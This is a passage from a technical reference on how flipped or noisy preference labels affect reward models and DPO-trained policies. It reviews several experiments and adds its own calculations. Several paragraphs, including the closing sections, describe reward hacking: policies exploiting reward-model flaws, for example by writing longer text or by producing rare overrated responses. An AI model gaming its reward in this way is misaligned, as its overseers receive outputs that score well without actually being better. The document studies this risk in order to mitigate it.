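Other measurements show real changes in what the models learned. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps. Accuracy against the recorded labels fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right (calculated for this reference). Some of these changes would also occur between two runs on identical data.

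The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, longer responses still tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. This tendency must come from the network or the training procedure. Such tendencies influence the ranking more as flips weaken the evidence in the labels.

### Swapping easy or hard pairs

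Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins preserved most of the signal, whereas swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both networks. DeBERTa changed its ranking on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swaps and on 40% after the small-margin swaps.

The theory predicts the opposite. In the averaging model with separation S = 0.5, flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest lead changes the average from 0.5τ to −0.5τ, which reverses the learned preference. Flipping the 30% closest to zero barely changes the average (calculated for this reference).

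Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. The logistic loss does give them more weight than easy pairs, which the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But when an easy pair's label is flipped, the model's ranking contradicts the new label by a wide margin, so the loss gives that pair more weight than a close one.

The definition of a small margin could matter. If it includes strongly negative margins, many of the "hard" pairs have labels that already disagree with the scoring model. Flipping those labels would make them agree with the model, which should also do little harm. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it to decide which labels to check.

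### Randomised labels are not flipped labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise in labels that also record how strong a preference is. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,700 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose seven-level scale runs from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns the boundaries between the levels.

One test replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. If the original label expressed a preference, the random draw reverses its direction with probability 3/7, keeps it with probability 3/7 and produces a tie with probability 1/7. Randomising 25% of such labels therefore reverses only 10.7% of them.

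A random label averages zero, so randomising a share q of the labels multiplies the average preference by 1 − q. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. Randomising 50% of labels and flipping 25% therefore both halve the average preference. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models. The middle columns were calculated for this reference.

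| Labels randomised | Preferences reversed | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21.4% | 25% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32.1% | 37.5% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 42.9% | 50% | 0.532 |

Performance fell by 3.5 to 4.7 points at each of the first three steps and by 19 points at the last. The first column does not list flip rates. Reading it that way would imply that the model tolerates 75% wrong labels, which is impossible with random flips.

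A second test moved labels up or down by one level. Even when every label moved, the RewardBench average was 0.846. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this stability to their learned boundaries, but a one-level shift cannot reverse a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

The averages under shifted labels ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no steady trend, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% of labels randomised is about as large as that range, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the drop at 50% is more convincing.

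### Does the damage follow the predicted curve?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how label noise affects the responses of models trained with DPO. They trained T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on summaries and dialogues, then used a larger reward model to measure its win rate, the share of its responses that beat those of the starting model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. The win rate was still above 50% at 45% noise, but it fell below 50% when the labels were completely random.

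Later results with larger models show a similar pattern. In the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues described earlier, plain DPO's win rate on dialogues fell about twice as much when the flip rate rose from 20% to 40% as when it rose from 0% to 20%.

Gao and colleagues also found no significant difference between random flips, Bradley–Terry uncertainty and Gaussian errors at the same average noise rate. Theory suggests that errors on pairs with similar rewards should do less harm. If reward differences follow a normal distribution, Bradley–Terry uncertainty that makes 30% of labels wrong weakens the average reward gap about as much as random flips at 22% (calculated for this reference). A difference this small would be hard to detect in the flat part of the curve. It should be easier to detect above 40% noise, where the curve is steep, so the result counts somewhat against the theory.

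The evidence mostly suggests that greater separation makes preference learning more robust to flipped labels. In Im and Li's experiments, training was more robust to flips for the well-separated behaviour than for the poorly separated one. In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, randomising half the labels lowered RewardBench scores by 1.9 points on safety pairs and 4.7 on ordinary chat, but by 9.2 on chat pairs chosen to be difficult. However, these categories also differ in subject, and the benchmark doesn't measure their true reward gaps.

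### An experiment that varies both noise and dataset size

A direct test of sample complexity must vary the number of training pairs and the flip rate together. Only one experiment in this section does so, apart from Im and Li's work on artificial data. The others use a single dataset size or change it only as a side effect of removing suspect pairs.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, then repeated the training with 25% of labels flipped. The table shows the results of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for two generations of Gemma, both with about 2 billion parameters.

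| Base model and pairs | Unified-Feedback, clean | Unified-Feedback, 25% flipped | RewardBench, clean | RewardBench, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 1, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

Flipped test labels don't affect these figures. One of the other models trained on flipped labels scored 77.7% on Unified-Feedback. If the test labels had been flipped too, even a model that agreed perfectly with the original labels would have scored only 75%.

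More data clearly reduced the damage on RewardBench, where the loss fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points for Gemma 1 and from 8.2 to 1.1 for Gemma 2. On Unified-Feedback itself, the loss hardly changed for Gemma 1 (2.8 to 2.6 points) but fell from 3.3 to 2.1 for Gemma 2.

In theory, 400,000 noisy labels at ε = 0.25 should give the same accuracy as 100,000 clean ones, because the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is 4. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of dataset size, Gemma 1 should reach 70.1% and Gemma 2 should reach 75.3%. The measured values of 69.5% and 74.5% correspond to about 65,000 and 40,000 clean labels (calculated for this reference). Flips therefore appear to reduce accuracy somewhat more than the theory predicts. But with 8,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could be due to chance.

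Duan and colleagues designed a reward model to resist noise and misleading features. It represents each response with a small number of non-negative factors. With 40,000 pairs and Gemma 1, it beat the ordinary model by 5.4 points on clean labels and 5.8 on flipped ones. The advantage is almost the same in both cases, so most of it has little to do with correcting flips. They also trained their model with a learning rate five times as high as the ordinary model's, which could account for some of the improvement.

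A separate test with clean labels varied the number of preference pairs from 1,000 to 20,000. The paper's model matched the ordinary model's RewardBench score with a twentieth of the data. The harm from noise therefore depends on the method as well as on N and ε, and a better model can offset part of it.

### Cleaning preference data

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can try to remove or reverse them before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four preference datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The datasets had no added flips, and it was not known which labels were wrong, so the benchmark measures only the quality of the resulting policy.

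The most reliable method used six public reward models and removed every pair for which more than half of them disagreed with the label. A variant reversed those labels instead. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to responses from Llama-3-8B after DPO.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
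| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

In the experiments, removing the suspect labels gave the best result on all four datasets, which wrong labels alone can't easily explain. If most of the suspect labels are wrong, reversing them should help more than removing them, and if most are right, keeping them should be best. In the averaging model, removal should therefore fall between the other two, apart from a small benefit when the labels are close to random.

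Many suspect pairs seem harmful whichever response is labeled as preferred. When Yeh and Li examined 50 of them from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. They trained the model to imitate the preferred responses before DPO, so removing a pair of bad responses keeps the model from imitating either one, while reversing the label only changes which one it imitates.

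Across five base models and four datasets, removal by majority vote raised the average score in 15 of 20 cases. The reward model used for scoring may share some of the committee's biases, even though it was not part of the committee.

The best share of pairs to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li recommend 20–30%, which they consider close to the known noise rate in datasets such as HH-RLHF. One method removed the pairs with the smallest estimated reward gaps, and its average score was highest at 30% removal for HH-RLHF, 20% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% for HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, removing any amount from 10% to 40% gave a lower score than removing none.

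Their second measure, the win-tie rate, seems to favour cleaning more strongly, but it counts ties as successes, so a policy would have a rate above 50% against an equally good one. One method reached 67.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF even though its average score was slightly below that of the policy trained without cleaning.

Despite the good results described earlier, robust DPO scored lower than plain DPO on all four of the benchmark's datasets when the data was not cleaned, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Removing suspect pairs improved its score on every dataset. A loss that works well against random flips may be less useful when the problems in the data are bad prompts and poor responses.

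### From correct rankings to good policies

Preference risk depends only on the order of two responses, whereas policy training also uses the size of their rewards. Random flips can therefore harm a policy without causing any ranking errors. The table, calculated for this reference, uses the earlier example with true rewards A = 3, B = 2.8 and C = 0 and β = 1. It assumes that annotators compare all three pairs equally often and provide unlimited labels.

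| Flip rate | Learned rewards (A, B, C) | Preference risk | Shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00, 2.80, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.25, 1.15, 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.38, 0.35, 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

The learned rewards are too small to outweigh the penalty for leaving the reference model, so the policy produces the bad response C too often. A smaller penalty solves the problem here, and at ε = 0.2, reducing β from 1 to 0.4 removes the whole shortfall. When the gaps vary more, no single value of β can fully correct this, because the cap on the log-odds shrinks large gaps more than small ones.

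A reward model with a low preference risk can also make rare but serious errors. For example, a reward model might be accurate except that it overrates one response in a thousand by 10. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain such a response, so the error barely affects the preference risk. But an exactly optimised policy with β = 1 would produce one of these responses about 96% of the time, because the error multiplies their odds by e^10 ≈ 22,000. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses is much safer, since only 6% of such sets contain an overrated response (calculated for this reference).

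Real reward models have weaknesses that a policy could exploit in this way. Duan and colleagues tested the ordinary Gemma 1 reward model on pairs whose rejected response was deliberately longer and better formatted. It ranked only 33.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% of its usual test pairs. A policy trained against it could earn a higher score just by writing longer text.

The size of errors may be a better measure of this danger than their number. On RewardBench, the method of Afsharrad and colleagues made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433 with an average margin of 3.8. Some of the reduction in margin may come from smaller rewards overall, because their method uses a penalty to limit the scale of rewards and the comparison didn't adjust for scale.

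In theory, a reward model's accuracy matters but does not alone determine how well training works. Razin and colleagues describe accuracy as determining whether a higher learned reward also means a higher true reward. Reward variance limits how quickly a policy improves. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn from the policy, so it depends on which responses that policy tends to produce. They proved that the best reward model for one language model can therefore be a poor choice for another. In their experiments, training against an imperfect reward model with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training against the true reward.

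Direct evidence that flipped labels harm a policy through its reward model is limited. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than choosing at random. But the chosen responses were scored by the reward model trained without swaps, so the test measured agreement with that model rather than human judgments of quality. Wu also notes that the top score from every reward model rose as it chose from more responses, but this happens with any scoring rule because adding candidates can never lower the highest score.

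Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against reward models learned from flipped labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model trained with their noise-resistant method explained 77% of the variation in true scores, compared with 64% for the ordinary reward model. A language model judge rated the resulting policies 1–5 percentage points safer on three benchmarks than those trained with the ordinary reward model. Better reward models therefore led to better policies, but the gains were modest. The comparison did not include a policy trained on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the harm from label noise the method removed.
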